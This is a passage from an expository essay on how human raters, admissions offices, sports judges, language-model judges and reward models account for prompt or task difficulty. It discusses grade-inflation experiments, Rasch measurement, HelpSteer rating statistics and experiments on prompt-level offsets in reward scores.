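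This is the paper's clearest evidence that people overlook difficulty, because leniency was random and so unrelated to skill. But the mistake made little difference to the results. The contestants whom participants picked averaged 3.56 out of 10 right in the second round, compared with 3.67 for the three who had been most accurate in the first. Participants earned 50 cents plus tickets for a 50-dollar prize draw, so many may not have bothered to compare the guesses.

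Swift and colleagues analysed 17,504 real applications to four selective business schools, controlling for test scores, the reputation of the applicant's college and other characteristics. An extra tenth of a point in the college's average grade helped an applicant about as much as being an extra tenth of a point above that average, so the schools seem not to have corrected for lenient grading. A college average 0.17 points higher (one standard deviation) raised the odds of moving from rejection to the waiting list, or from the waiting list to acceptance, by about 31 percent.

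Colleges with higher grades may have better students in ways the controls miss, so this result is harder to interpret than the experiments. Admissions offices may also lack the information they need, since staff in the first study estimated that they knew the average grade at an applicant's college in only 62 percent of cases.

Francesca Gino, a co-author of both papers, has faced accusations of fabricating data in other work, which she denies. Her collaborators document who handled their data on a site called Many Co-Authors. Moore reports there that she didn't collect the data for any of the four studies in the 2013 paper or the three experiments in the 2010 paper.

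A newer experiment by a different team supports the same conclusion. In *Grade Inflation and the Interpretation of Labor Market Signals*, Pu, Abel and Carpenter (2026) recruited 926 people to act as hiring managers and paid bonuses for accurate judgements. One group saw candidates' mathematics test results as nine letter grades from C− to A+, another saw only B−, B and B+, and a third saw only A−, A and A+. The researchers explained in the instructions that all three schemes graded the same candidates and that, within each scheme, every grade went to about the same number of people. A B− in the second scheme and an A− in the third therefore both meant that a candidate was in the bottom third.

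The managers first estimated the lowest score that would earn each grade, then estimated individual candidates' scores.

| Grade | Estimated lowest score for the grade | Average score assigned to candidates |
|---|---|---|
| B− | 61.7 | 67.7 |
| B | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| B+ | 79.2 | 85.5 |
| A− | 61.9 | 72.1 |
| A | 72.8 | 80.3 |
| A+ | 81.0 | 90.2 |

The two groups put the cut-offs in almost the same places, so they understood that an A− was no harder to get than a B−. Yet they gave candidates with an A− 4.4 more points, about half the distance between neighbouring grades. They also offered higher wages to candidates with the inflated grades. Pu and colleagues suggest that managers treated these candidates as an unusually able group, despite the instructions. Raters may therefore fail to correct for a lenient standard even when they have been told how lenient it is and have shown that they understand.

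### Separate marks and their limits

When difficulty and execution are scored separately, judges don't have to adjust for difficulty in their heads. The people who write the rules decide how to combine the scores, and their decision is public. Gymnastics adds the difficulty score to the execution score, much like a prompt offset, so a given improvement in execution is worth the same in any routine. Diving multiplies the execution marks by difficulty, so the same improvement is worth more on a harder dive. If three judges' marks count, raising each from 5 to 6 adds 4.5 points on a dive rated 1.5 and 9 points on a dive rated 3. Multiplication also magnifies any difficulty bias already in the judges' marks.

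Both rules influence which tasks athletes choose, just as offsets can influence a policy that affects its own prompts. In sport, the rule-makers partly intend this, because they want athletes to attempt hard tasks.

Separate panels can't guarantee independent marks, because the execution judges still watch the whole routine. Rotthoff points out that most of them know roughly how hard a routine will be before it starts, because they have seen it at earlier competitions or in the warm-up. But the separate difficulty score lets researchers look for a bias that a single mark would hide.

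An admissions office could make a similar correction by subtracting each college's average grade. A college may have a high average because it grades leniently or because its students are good, and mean subtraction removes both advantages, as it does elsewhere. In Swift and colleagues' data, colleges' average grades correlated at 0.62 with a well-known ranking of their quality. To separate the two causes, the office needs something that links the colleges, such as a test that students at all of them take.

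### Many-facet Rasch measurement

Many-facet Rasch measurement, which Linacre developed in the 1980s, uses such links to estimate ability, difficulty and the severity of raters together. It extends the basic Rasch model with a term for the rater. For a performance that either passes or fails,

P(pass) = σ(θ − b − c)

where θ is the performer's ability, b the difficulty of the task and c the severity of the rater. If ability is 2, difficulty 1 and severity 0, the performer passes 73 percent of the time. A rater with a severity of 1 would pass the same performer only 50 percent of the time. On a scale with more than two marks, the model applies the same formula to the choice between each mark and the one below it, with an extra constant for each step.

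If one rater marks only the easy task and another marks only the hard one, the results show only the sum of task difficulty and rater severity for each task. A hard task with a lenient rater then looks the same as an easier task with a stricter rater. To separate the two, the design has to include raters who mark both tasks and performers who attempt both, or else assign people to tasks at random.

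Even a fully linked design can't detect an allowance for difficulty that all raters share. Suppose performers have an ability of 2, raters have a severity of 0, and the two tasks have difficulties of 0 and 2.

| Raters' behaviour | Pass rate on the easy task | Pass rate on the hard task |
|---|---|---|
| No rater allows for difficulty | 88% | 50% |
| Every rater is 1 point more lenient on the hard task | 88% | 73% |

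The model fits the second row perfectly by estimating the hard task's difficulty as 1 instead of 2. The estimates of ability are still right, because everyone who attempts the hard task gets the same allowance. That may be good enough for an examiner who only wants to compare candidates, but the results don't show how good the performances on the hard task were in absolute terms.

If only one of two raters allows for difficulty, their pass rates agree on the easy task and differ on the hard one. Analysts can detect this by adding a term to their statistical model for each combination of rater and task. They still can't tell from the marks alone whether one rater was too generous on the hard task or the other too harsh.

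### What carries over to raters of model responses

Part of this applies to rewards as a matter of arithmetic. If raters add the same amount to every response to a hard prompt, this creates a prompt offset, which doesn't change the best policy in one-turn training but can change which responses pass a filter. If they add points only when the policy succeeds, they also change the gaps between good and bad responses. Suppose raters give the best answer on H an extra 2 points because finding the error was hard. The gain from 3 to 8 then counts as a gain of 7, and training favours improving H over E by seven to one instead of five to one.

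The limits of many-facet measurement also apply to rating model responses. If a developer's raters all mark a shared set of responses to different prompts, the developer can find out whether one rater is unusually lenient on proofs, but not whether all of them are.

Unlike researchers who study gymnasts, developers can run every policy on every prompt, so the better policies don't end up with the harder prompts. They still need an independent measure of quality to tell whether low marks on hard prompts come from harsh raters or poor answers. For some tasks, a program that checks the answer can provide one.

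These studies don't show whether people who rate model responses make either error. Correspondence bias concerns judgements of people, and a rater can score a response without forming a view of the model's ability. The admissions staff knew each college's average grade, and the hiring managers knew roughly what share of candidates got each grade. Someone who rates a response usually has to guess the difficulty from the prompt, which could make raters correct less for difficulty or correct for the wrong things.

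The weight-guessing experiment suggests a direct test of whether raters allow for difficulty. Two groups of raters would mark the same responses to a set of prompts. One group would learn, truthfully, that most small models fail on each prompt, and the other that most of the largest models succeed on it. If the first group gave higher marks for quality, its raters would be allowing for difficulty, since the responses were identical.

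## How people and language models rate answers to different prompts

How much ratings vary between prompts gives some idea of which standard raters use. In the running example, the six stipulated values average 8 on E, the temperature conversion, and 4 on H, the proof. This difference accounts for 46 percent of the variance in the values. If raters instead reported regret (how far each answer falls short of the best one), the figure would be 33 percent. If they reported how each answer compares with the average for its prompt, or where it ranks, the figure would be zero, because every prompt would have the same average.

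The between-prompt share estimates this fraction from a few rated responses per prompt. An average of a few ratings varies partly by chance, so the estimate subtracts the variation expected from chance alone, which can make it slightly negative. When each prompt has two responses, the share is roughly the correlation between their ratings.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated it for the human helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 and its predecessor, HelpSteer.

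| Dataset | Prompts | Between-prompt share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, validation | 378 | 0.26 | 0.20 to 0.33 |
| HelpSteer, training | 7,485 | 0.24 | 0.22 to 0.25 |
| HelpSteer2, validation | 519 | −0.01 | −0.11 to 0.10 |
| HelpSteer2, training | 10,160 | 0.02 | −0.01 to 0.04 |

In HelpSteer, a response tends to have a higher rating if the other responses to its prompt do, but in HelpSteer2 the ratings of a prompt's two responses are almost unrelated. Random errors in ratings lower the share, but they can't explain this difference. HelpSteer's ratings should contain more random error, because each response has only one rater, while HelpSteer2 averages three. Correcting for these errors raises HelpSteer's share to between 0.32 and 0.55 and leaves the share in HelpSteer2's training set at 0.02.

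These figures don't show which standard the raters used. A share near zero could mean that the raters adjusted for the prompt, or that the answers were about equally good on every prompt. A positive share can also come from things other than quality. In a set of Reddit comments, for example, the between-post share of logged vote counts fell from 0.49 to 0.39 after Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the effect of each post's exposure.

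### Rating responses alone or in pairs

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, had one 43-billion-parameter model write four responses to each prompt. Many of the prompts were requests to summarise, rewrite or extract information from a text. About 200 annotators rated the responses, each one independently of the others.

For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) took over 95 percent of the prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. They collected two responses to each prompt, always from different sources. Most responses came from several generations of Nvidia models, and the rest came from another company's model or from people. At least three of about 1,000 annotators rated each response. Each annotator rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which Wang and colleagues thought would give "more calibrated" scores, so that a much better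 response would get a much higher rating. The annotators then chose which response they preferred and how strongly (*HelpSteer2-Preference*), so they had a reason to compare the two while rating them.

One hypothesis is that seeing two responses together makes raters grade them relative to each other. Raters might treat the pair's average as the standard, and so give a middling rating to any response that is average for its prompt. Or they might keep the average where it is and exaggerate the gap, turning ratings of 2 and 3 into 1.5 and 3.5. Exaggeration also lowers the between-prompt share, because pushing the two ratings apart makes them less correlated. If raters had seen HelpSteer's responses in pairs and exaggerated every gap by only a quarter, the share would have fallen from 0.24 to about 0.02, HelpSteer2's figure.

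Another explanation is that HelpSteer2's responses came from models of very different strength, so we would expect larger rating gaps between responses to the same prompt even if raters used the same standard. The standard deviation of the ratings rose from 0.98 in HelpSteer to 1.27 in HelpSteer2, which lets us split the variance.

| Variance of helpfulness ratings | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
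| Between prompts | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Within prompts | 0.73 | 1.58 |
| Total | 0.96 | 1.61 |

If only the variance within prompts had grown, HelpSteer2's share would be 0.13, so more varied responses could explain about half of the drop. The rest must come from something that also reduced the variance between prompts, such as the rating protocol, the raters, the prompts, or models good enough to handle almost every prompt.

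For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had a language model rate each prompt's complexity on a five-point scale, then sampled evenly across the levels, except that the highest got double weight. Yet helpfulness hardly fell as prompts got longer (the correlation was −0.08), and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no clear difference in human ratings between the longer and shorter halves of the single-turn prompts. We would expect this if raters made allowances for demanding prompts, or if the models handled demanding prompts as well as easier ones.

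Modrzejewski and Radzikowski warn that the two datasets differ in response source, raters and protocol, and that their analysis can't separate the effects of these differences. So I would treat the pairing hypothesis as plausible but untested.

A direct test would be to randomly assign raters to see HelpSteer2's responses alone or in pairs. If the share rose when raters saw one response at a time, pairing would be at least part of the cause. Showing the same response next to a stronger one for some raters and a weaker one for others would measure how much the paired response affects the rating.

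### Comparing answers to different prompts

Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, asked raters to compare answers to different prompts. They began with comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, which was either a Reddit post to summarise or a request to an assistant. They then picked one response to each prompt at random, paired it with a response to another prompt, and asked raters which was better.

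When both responses had won their earlier comparisons, or both had lost, raters preferred one of them 71 percent of the time and called a tie the rest of the time. When one had won and the other had lost, raters preferred the earlier loser 19 percent of the time and called a tie 28 percent of the time.

Bansal and colleagues draw their conclusion about human and machine raters together, so these percentages don't measure people alone. They collected about 50,000 comparisons from ChatGPT and 2,000 from people, counting both same-prompt and different-prompt pairs. When people rated different-prompt pairs, they could call a tie if the two prompts had been answered equally well or badly. ChatGPT had to choose, but it judged each pair twice with the order reversed, and a tie meant that it had changed its answer. Their counts of ChatGPT's labels show that, for summaries, it chose consistently for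 about 65 percent of different-prompt pairs and 61 percent of same-prompt pairs. For the assistant data, the figures were 66 and 73 percent.

Some earlier losers are bound to beat earlier winners, though Bansal and colleagues were surprised by how often they won or tied. Suppose two prompts are equally difficult, each has two responses, and raters never make mistakes. The loser on one prompt beats the winner on the other only if both of the first prompt's responses are better than both of the second's. If all orders of the four responses are equally likely, this happens one time in six, or about 17 percent. In the study, the earlier loser won 26 percent of the comparisons that weren't ties. Ordinary rating errors or real differences between prompts could easily account for the rest. For example, the 7 loses to the 8 on E and the 3 beats the 1 on H, but the 7 is better than the 3.

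Human raters had to decide whether response A answered instruction A better than response B answered instruction B. This standard is relative to difficulty, because raters judge each response by how well it meets the demands of its own prompt. A rater who followed it strictly might call the best answers on E and H a tie, although one is worth 9 and the other 8. The instructions also told raters to consider helpfulness and accuracy and to rely on their own preferences, so they may not all have followed the standard strictly. The study shows that people can usually make such comparisons when asked, but it doesn't show which standard they would choose for themselves.

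The table shows how often raters agreed with each other.

| | Same prompt | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, summaries | 69% | 62% |
| Two people, assistant data | 70.1% | 68.8% |
| A person and ChatGPT, summaries | 63% | 60% |
| A person and ChatGPT, assistant data | 72% | 71% |

The paper's text gives average human agreement on different prompts as 68 percent, but the table's figures for different prompts, 62 and 68.8, average 65.4. The paper's overall average of 67.5 percent also matches the table, so 68 is probably a mistake. People therefore agreed about 4 points less often when the prompts differed, and nearly all of that drop came from summaries. If the 2,000 human comparisons were split evenly among the four settings, the drop of 7 points on summaries would be a little over two standard errors.

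Bansal and colleagues admit that some comparisons make little sense. It is hard to say whether a recipe for fried rice is a better answer than a response to someone who wants to steal a neighbour's wifi. They suggest pairing only fairly similar prompts, which would make the task easier but give less information about how very different prompts compare.

### Do cross-prompt comparisons give better labels?

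Sun and colleagues argue that comparing answers to different prompts should make labels more accurate. The better of two responses is easier to pick when the gap between them is large, and the gap tends to be larger when the prompts differ, because the prompts' averages differ too. In the running example, two responses to the same prompt differ by 3 points on average, while a response to E and a response to H differ by 4.2.

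Sun and colleagues model a rater who picks the better response with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the true gap in value between the two responses and β measures the rater's ability. If β is 1 and the values of responses to each prompt follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, raters label 67.5 percent of same-prompt pairs correctly. If the prompts' averages also follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, raters label 72.5 percent of randomly chosen different-prompt pairs correctly. Sun and colleagues prove that raters also do better on different-prompt pairs more generally, provided that values have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution of the same shape on every prompt and that accuracy rises with the gap at a diminishing rate.

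The proof relies on the strong assumption that raters' accuracy depends only on the true gap in quality between two answers, measured on one scale for all prompts. A rater who subtracts each prompt's average violates this assumption, because the 8 on H then looks 3 points better than the 9 on E. More labels from such raters would only increase the reward model's confidence that the 8 is better. The assumption also fails if raters find it harder to compare a proof with a temperature conversion than to compare two proofs with the same gap in quality.

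Bansal and colleagues' agreement figures give some reason to doubt that responses to different prompts are easier to compare than responses to the same prompt. If they were, people should have agreed more often on them, but they agreed less often on summaries and about as often on the assistant data. This isn't a clean test, though, because raters had to judge how well each response answered its own prompt. By that standard, average quality may have differed very little between prompts, so the quality gaps in different-prompt comparisons may not have been larger.

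Even if the premise holds, a more accurate label isn't always more useful. A comparison between the 9 on E and the 1 on H is easy to get right, but it mainly shows that answers to E tend to be better. That helps a developer filter a dataset across prompts, but it does little for one-turn training, which depends on how the 1, the 3 and the 8 on H compare with each other.

Bansal and colleagues did get better results from training on such comparisons. They extended direct preference optimisation (DPO) to pairs with different prompts by using the probability of the prompt and response together. The score of a response then becomes

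β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log(π(x)/π_ref(x))

where π(x) is the probability that the model assigns to the text of the prompt. The second term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it is a learned prompt offset. It can absorb the difference in level between two prompts, but it also means that the model can satisfy a comparison by making the winning prompt more likely instead of improving its answers.

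A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this method beat the dataset's own summaries 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 67.7 percent for DPO. On the assistant data, the rates were 75.0 and 71.7 percent. The new method was trained on about twice as many comparisons as DPO, but with the same total number it still reached 71.9 percent on summaries. ChatGPT both supplied the training labels and judged the results, which may have favoured methods that learned its preferences.

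Another experiment makes it doubtful that the gains came from careful judgements across prompts. Bansal and colleagues took an existing dataset, paired responses that had won on one prompt with responses that had lost on another, and assumed that the winners were better. By their earlier figures, raters would have disagreed or called a tie in almost half of such pairs. The new method still beat DPO by 1.8 percentage points on a public benchmark.

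### Judging by what was possible or expected

People may use a relative standard without being asked. In Knox and colleagues' delivery-vehicle experiment, regret predicted people's preferences better than summed reward did. A rater who used regret to compare answers to different prompts would prefer the 8 on H to the 8 on E, because a better answer was available on E.

The result doesn't establish that people make allowances for difficult prompts in general. The best route on a small grid is easy to see, but a rater reading an answer about a long proof may not know what the best answer would be. Regret also differs from summed reward partly because it takes account of the future, so participants may have cared more about where the vehicle ended up than about how well it could have done.

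MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, studied a different standard, the learner's own past performance. People gave positive or negative feedback to a simulated dog whose performance had improved, stayed the same or got worse by the last round. The dog behaved the same way in the last round in every case, but people gave it more favourable feedback if it had been improving. They seem to have judged whether the dog was doing better than usual, much as mean subtraction compares a response with the current policy's average.

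Like any score measured against the current policy, such feedback goes out of date as the learner improves. A reward model trained on both early and late feedback would therefore mix two standards. This may be less of a problem for chat models, because their raters usually see answers from several models and don't follow one learner's progress. Raters could still become stricter after seeing many strong answers.

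### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, which can score each response without seeing the others. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested how well such scores pick the best of several responses to a prompt. Landesberg used 5,000 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site, with four responses to each from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores from the dataset. He takes the reference scores as given and acknowledges that they are only proxies for true quality, so the results don't measure agreement with people.

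GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all responses, but at only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the response that GPT-5 scored highest captured 21.0 percent of the gain that a perfect choice would bring over a random one. On H, where a random choice is worth 4 on average and the best answer is worth 8, a judge that captured 21 percent of the gain would pick answers worth 4.84 on average.

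Landesberg's variance figures help to explain the difference. Prompt averages account for 74 percent of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81 percent of the variance in the reference scores. These are plain shares of variance, so they include some luck. Four unrelated scores per prompt would give about 25 percent by chance, and the estimates comparable to Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's would be about 65 and 75 percent. The overall correlation is made up of two parts:

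r = √(0.74 × 0.81) · r_between + √(0.26 × 0.19) · r_within

When r is 0.47 and r_within is 0.27, the second part is only 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts have higher-scoring responses, which implies a correlation of about 0.53 between the two sets of prompt averages.

GPT-5's average score clearly varied across prompts, so it wasn't grading each response against the others to its prompt. Its prompt averages weren't a very reliable guide to the reference averages, since the correlation between them was 0.53, which means they shared only 28 percent of their variance. Topic, length and style could all have shifted its scores for every response to a prompt, and Landesberg points out that difficulty is only one of many possible causes of such shifts.

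Rounding partly explains the within-prompt result. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two responses to the same prompt got the same score 67 percent of the time. When Landesberg showed it both responses and asked which was better, ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 percent on a matched set of 7,000 pairs, and the share of the possible gain it captured rose from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. When GPT-5 had scored two responses the same but their reference scores differed, its direct choice was right 78.5 percent of the time.

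Asking for direct choices between responses doesn't always help. It did worse than scoring each response separately in a stricter test that compared all four responses in pairs and accounted for the extra judgements. Like other same-prompt comparisons, direct choices also don't determine how high responses to one prompt should score relative to responses to another.

Five other judges showed the same pattern on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

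| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

GPT-5.2 may be a better judge, or it may share scoring tendencies with whatever produced the reference scores. All the figures also depend on which responses the judge compares. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although it was no better at telling similar responses apart.

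### Answers that are hard to check

A rater who can't check an answer may give it a typical rating, which can look like an allowance for difficulty. Suppose a typical rating is 6, and raters who are unsure about the answers on H rate them halfway between their true value and 6. True values of 1, 3 and 8 then become ratings of 3.5, 4.5 and 7. The average on H rises from 4 to 5, although no rater meant to be generous. The improvement from 3 to 8 also shrinks from 5 points to 2.5, so training would favour it over the 1-point improvement on E by only 2.5 to 1, instead of 5 to 1.

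This affects how to interpret the low between-prompt share in HelpSteer2, because uncertain raters would pull the averages of hard prompts towards those of easy ones. But Wang and colleagues removed much of the material that raters would have found hardest to check. They filtered out prompts containing code because the annotators lacked the expertise. If three annotators' helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more rated the response, and the dataset includes only the three ratings that agreed best. Wang and colleagues then dropped the prompts on which raters still disagreed by more than 2 points, which removed about 10 percent of the samples.

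Together with clearer guidelines, these steps raised agreement on helpfulness from 0.47 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of that increase comes from discarding ratings that disagreed with the others. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate the reliability of a single rater at 0.48 using all the ratings and 0.78 using only the three that were kept. The published ratings therefore make people look better at judging difficult answers than they are.

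Language-model judges also become less accurate when a comparison is close. When GPT-5 chose directly between responses it had scored as ties, it was right 66.3 percent of the time if the reference scores were close and 94.1 percent if they were far apart. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two smaller judges compare a lightly fine-tuned model's responses with the original model's. On at least 73 percent of the prompts, each judge failed to give the same verdict when the order of the responses changed.

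Answers to a difficult prompt can still be far apart in quality. The best two answers are 1 point apart on E and 5 points apart on H, so a judge might rank them more accurately on H even though the proof is much harder to check. To measure how ease of checking affects ratings, researchers could have two groups rate the same answers and give only one group a verified solution. Any difference in accuracy or leniency between the groups would then come from how easily they could check the answers.

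## What the prompt-level part of a reward model's score contains

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt do not determine a reward model's average score on each prompt, but a trained model still has some average on every prompt. Subtracting these averages discards information if they show how good the responses are, but not if they are noise. The averages could also depend on the prompt's topic, or on features such as length that responses to the same prompt tend to share.

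Prompt difficulty can affect a reward model's score in two ways. Policies usually write worse answers to hard prompts, so accurate absolute scores will be lower on them. In the running example, the average score is 8 on E (the temperature conversion) and 4 on H (the proof). A reward model can also add or subtract points for difficulty beyond any difference in the answers, and only this second effect is a distortion if scores are meant to be absolute.

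### Predicting the average from the prompt

Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, asked whether one can predict a language model's average score on a prompt before the model writes a response. They took 1,000 prompts from each of four categories and had five Llama and Gemma models write 32 responses to each prompt. Three reward models, all trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, scored the responses. Hasanaliyev and colleagues then converted each prompt into 1,024 numbers with a standard embedding model, and fitted a linear probe, or weighted sum of those numbers, to the average scores on half of the prompts.

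The table shows R², the fraction of the variance in average scores that the probe predicts, measured on the other half. Each range covers the five language models.

| Reward model | All prompts | Coding | Mathematics | Instruction following | General chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.34 | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.39 to 0.49 |
| GRM-2B | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.61 | −0.21 to 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
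| InternLM | 0.22 to 0.44 | 0.17 to 0.36 | 0.02 to 0.12 | −0.14 to 0.06 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

A negative value means that the probe did worse than always guessing the category's average. Still, a simple probe predicts a good deal of the prompt-level part of the score, which the training loss doesn't determine. Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate that reward models may learn a single scale because they are trained on many prompts with only a few responses each, and a single scale helps them generalise. They also speculate that some responses, such as refusals, may get low scores whatever the prompt.

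The result makes it unlikely that the averages are pure noise, but it doesn't show that they measure difficulty. The average score on a prompt is the average value of the responses plus the offset c(x), and the probe predicts only the sum. If the averages are 8 on E and 4 on H, the scores could be accurate, or the responses to both prompts could be worth 6 on average, with offsets of +2 and −2. A reward model that added 3 points to every response to a cookery prompt would also have predictable averages. Even an arbitrary offset left over from the network's starting weights could be predictable if it was similar for similar prompts.

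Hasanaliyev and colleagues also used the probes for routing, sending each prompt to the language model with the best predicted score after allowing for its cost. This gave a better trade-off between reward and cost than sending every prompt to the same model. Because routing compares language models on the same prompt, the offset cancels. The result therefore shows that the probes learned which models do better on which prompts, but it gives no evidence about the offset.

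### Scores vary more between prompts than ratings do

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared the between-prompt share of reward models' scores with the share of human ratings for the same responses.

| Dataset (validation set) | Human ratings | Six reward models | Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 as judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.26 | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.60 and 0.55 |
| HelpSteer2 | −0.01 | 0.34 to 0.64 | 0.46 and 0.50 |

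Rating errors could explain much of the gap on HelpSteer, but not on HelpSteer2, where correcting for them hardly changes the human share.

The between-prompt share of variance can be high because scores vary too much between prompts or too little within them. To separate these, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski converted each model's scores into predictions of the human rating. On HelpSteer, the predictions had a between-prompt variance of 0.09 to 0.16, below the ratings' 0.22. This suggests that the high shares on HelpSteer come partly from reward models missing differences between responses to the same prompt. It doesn't rule out distorted averages, because predictions normally vary less than what they predict.

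On HelpSteer, the models' average scores for each prompt correlate with the raters' averages at 0.40 to 0.58, but this overstates the agreement about prompts because both averages come from the same four responses. One excellent response raises both. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took the model's average from two of the responses and the raters' average from the other two, the correlation fell to between 0.22 and 0.31. The raters' averages for the two pairs correlated at only 0.38, so even a perfect reward model could not have scored very high on this test. Correcting for chance variation in both averages gives a true correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. If it is 0.5, about a quarter of the variation in the models' prompt levels matches what raters saw as quality.

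On HelpSteer2, the same test gave correlations within 0.08 of zero. The average human rating there barely varies from prompt to prompt, so the prompt-level part of the models' scores, which makes up a third to two thirds of their variance, doesn't reflect anything those raters expressed.

### Replacing the prompt

To find out where the prompt-level part of a score comes from, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every response's real prompt with the same short instruction, such as "Please respond.", and scored the responses again. An offset that depended only on the prompt would then be the same for every response, so it would no longer cause differences between their scores.

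The shares hardly fell with the fixed instruction. On HelpSteer2 they ranged from 0.44 to 0.59 across the six reward models, and for two models they rose. Responses to the same prompt resemble each other in topic, vocabulary and format, so a model that reacts to those features will give them similar scores even without seeing the prompt.

However, the averages themselves often changed without the real prompt. On HelpSteer2, the averages with and without it had a correlation of 0.81 for one reward model and only 0.14 for another. On HelpSteer, the correlation with human averages fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 with the real prompt to between −0.03 and 0.15 without it. The information about quality therefore depends on reading the response with its prompt. A between-prompt share of a given size may contain a lot of that information or almost none.

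Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, make a related distinction between a prompt-free part of the score, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related part, which depends on both the prompt and the response. When they replaced the prompts in a reward model's training data with random others, the gaps between chosen and rejected responses stayed centred near their original values. Unlike a prompt offset, the prompt-free part can differ between two responses to the same prompt and so change their order. But if all the responses to a prompt share a feature that the model scores highly, the prompt-free part raises that prompt's average score just as an offset would.

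Response length and complexity both look like weak candidates for the shared feature. Removing the effect of response length lowered the six shares on HelpSteer2 by at most 0.05. Complexity is the rating closest to a measure of difficulty, and raters gave responses to the same prompt similar complexity ratings, with a between-prompt share of 0.63. But removing the effect of rated complexity and verbosity changed the models' shares by at most 0.02.

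All 17 reward models tested gave lower average scores to responses on the longer half of HelpSteer2's single-turn prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings showed no clear difference. For 10 of the 17, the drop was clearly larger than any drop in the human ratings. Longer prompts tend to ask for more, so the models may give lower scores to answers to demanding requests, or the raters may adjust for difficulty in a way the models don't. But substantial differences remained when the fixed instruction replaced the prompts, so the responses to long prompts must also differ in ways that affect the score. Splitting the prompts by topic instead of length moved the averages by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

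### Selecting responses across prompts

It is easier to test whether the prompt-level part of the score is useful than to determine what it contains. In the filtering experiment described earlier, subtracting the average score of reference responses lowered the rated helpfulness of the top 30 percent by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The subtraction did not change the order of responses within each prompt, so the whole loss came from choosing different prompts.

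Modrzejewski and Radzikowski break the loss down using an identity:

change in average = fraction replaced × (average rating of the new responses − average rating of those they replace)

For the reward model with the largest drop in average rating, subtraction replaced half of the 454 selected responses. The new responses averaged 2.65 and the ones they replaced averaged 3.31, so the average for the whole selection fell by 0.33 (0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33). Across the six models, the selection lost 29 to 102 responses from the third of prompts with the best-rated answers and gained 28 to 91 from the third with the worst-rated answers.

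The loss appeared at every retention level from 10 to 70 percent, and also when the two Claude models did the scoring, where it was 0.10 and 0.22 points. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried subtracting different fractions of the reference average, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They picked the best fraction on half of the prompts, and in 11 of 12 cases it was 0, meaning no subtraction.

Results were similar on two other datasets with different measures of quality. For summaries of news articles, judged by how much of the important content they included, selection got worse for five of the six models, though one of those five declines could be due to chance. On IFEval, where a program checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions, the pass rate of the selected responses fell by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models.

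The IFEval result is especially informative because rater leniency cannot affect it. All six responses passed on 218 of its 541 prompts, and all six failed on another 54. On these prompts, about half the total, ranking the responses better does not change the pass rate, so a selection can gain only by taking more responses from prompts that are easy for the policies. The raw scores evidently contain some information about which prompts are easy. This is difficulty in the harmless sense, since the answers to the hard prompts did fail.

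### Training on each prompt's average

If prompt averages contain useful information, training a reward model to predict them accurately should improve selection. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by training small Qwen models on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. They changed only the term in the regression loss for the error in the prompt's average.

The first version trained on each prompt's correct average rating. The second shuffled these averages, so each prompt got the average of another. The third left out the averages and trained only on gaps. If E and H were the only prompts, the first version's target scores would be 7, 8 and 9 on E and 1, 3 and 8 on H. The shuffled version's target scores would be 3, 4 and 5 on E and 5, 7 and 12 on H. In the third version, any scores with the right gaps would fit.

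Shuffling controls for side effects of having a second term at all, such as keeping scores within the range of the ratings. All versions used the same data order, number of updates and starting weights, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeated each with five random seeds. The table shows the results on 1,123 new prompts.

| Model and training target | Average rating of the top 30% | Accuracy within prompts |
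|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, correct averages | 3.35 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion, shuffled averages | 3.23 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion, no averages | 3.23 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion parameters, correct averages | 3.30 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion, shuffled averages | 3.18 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion, no averages | 3.20 | 74.2% |

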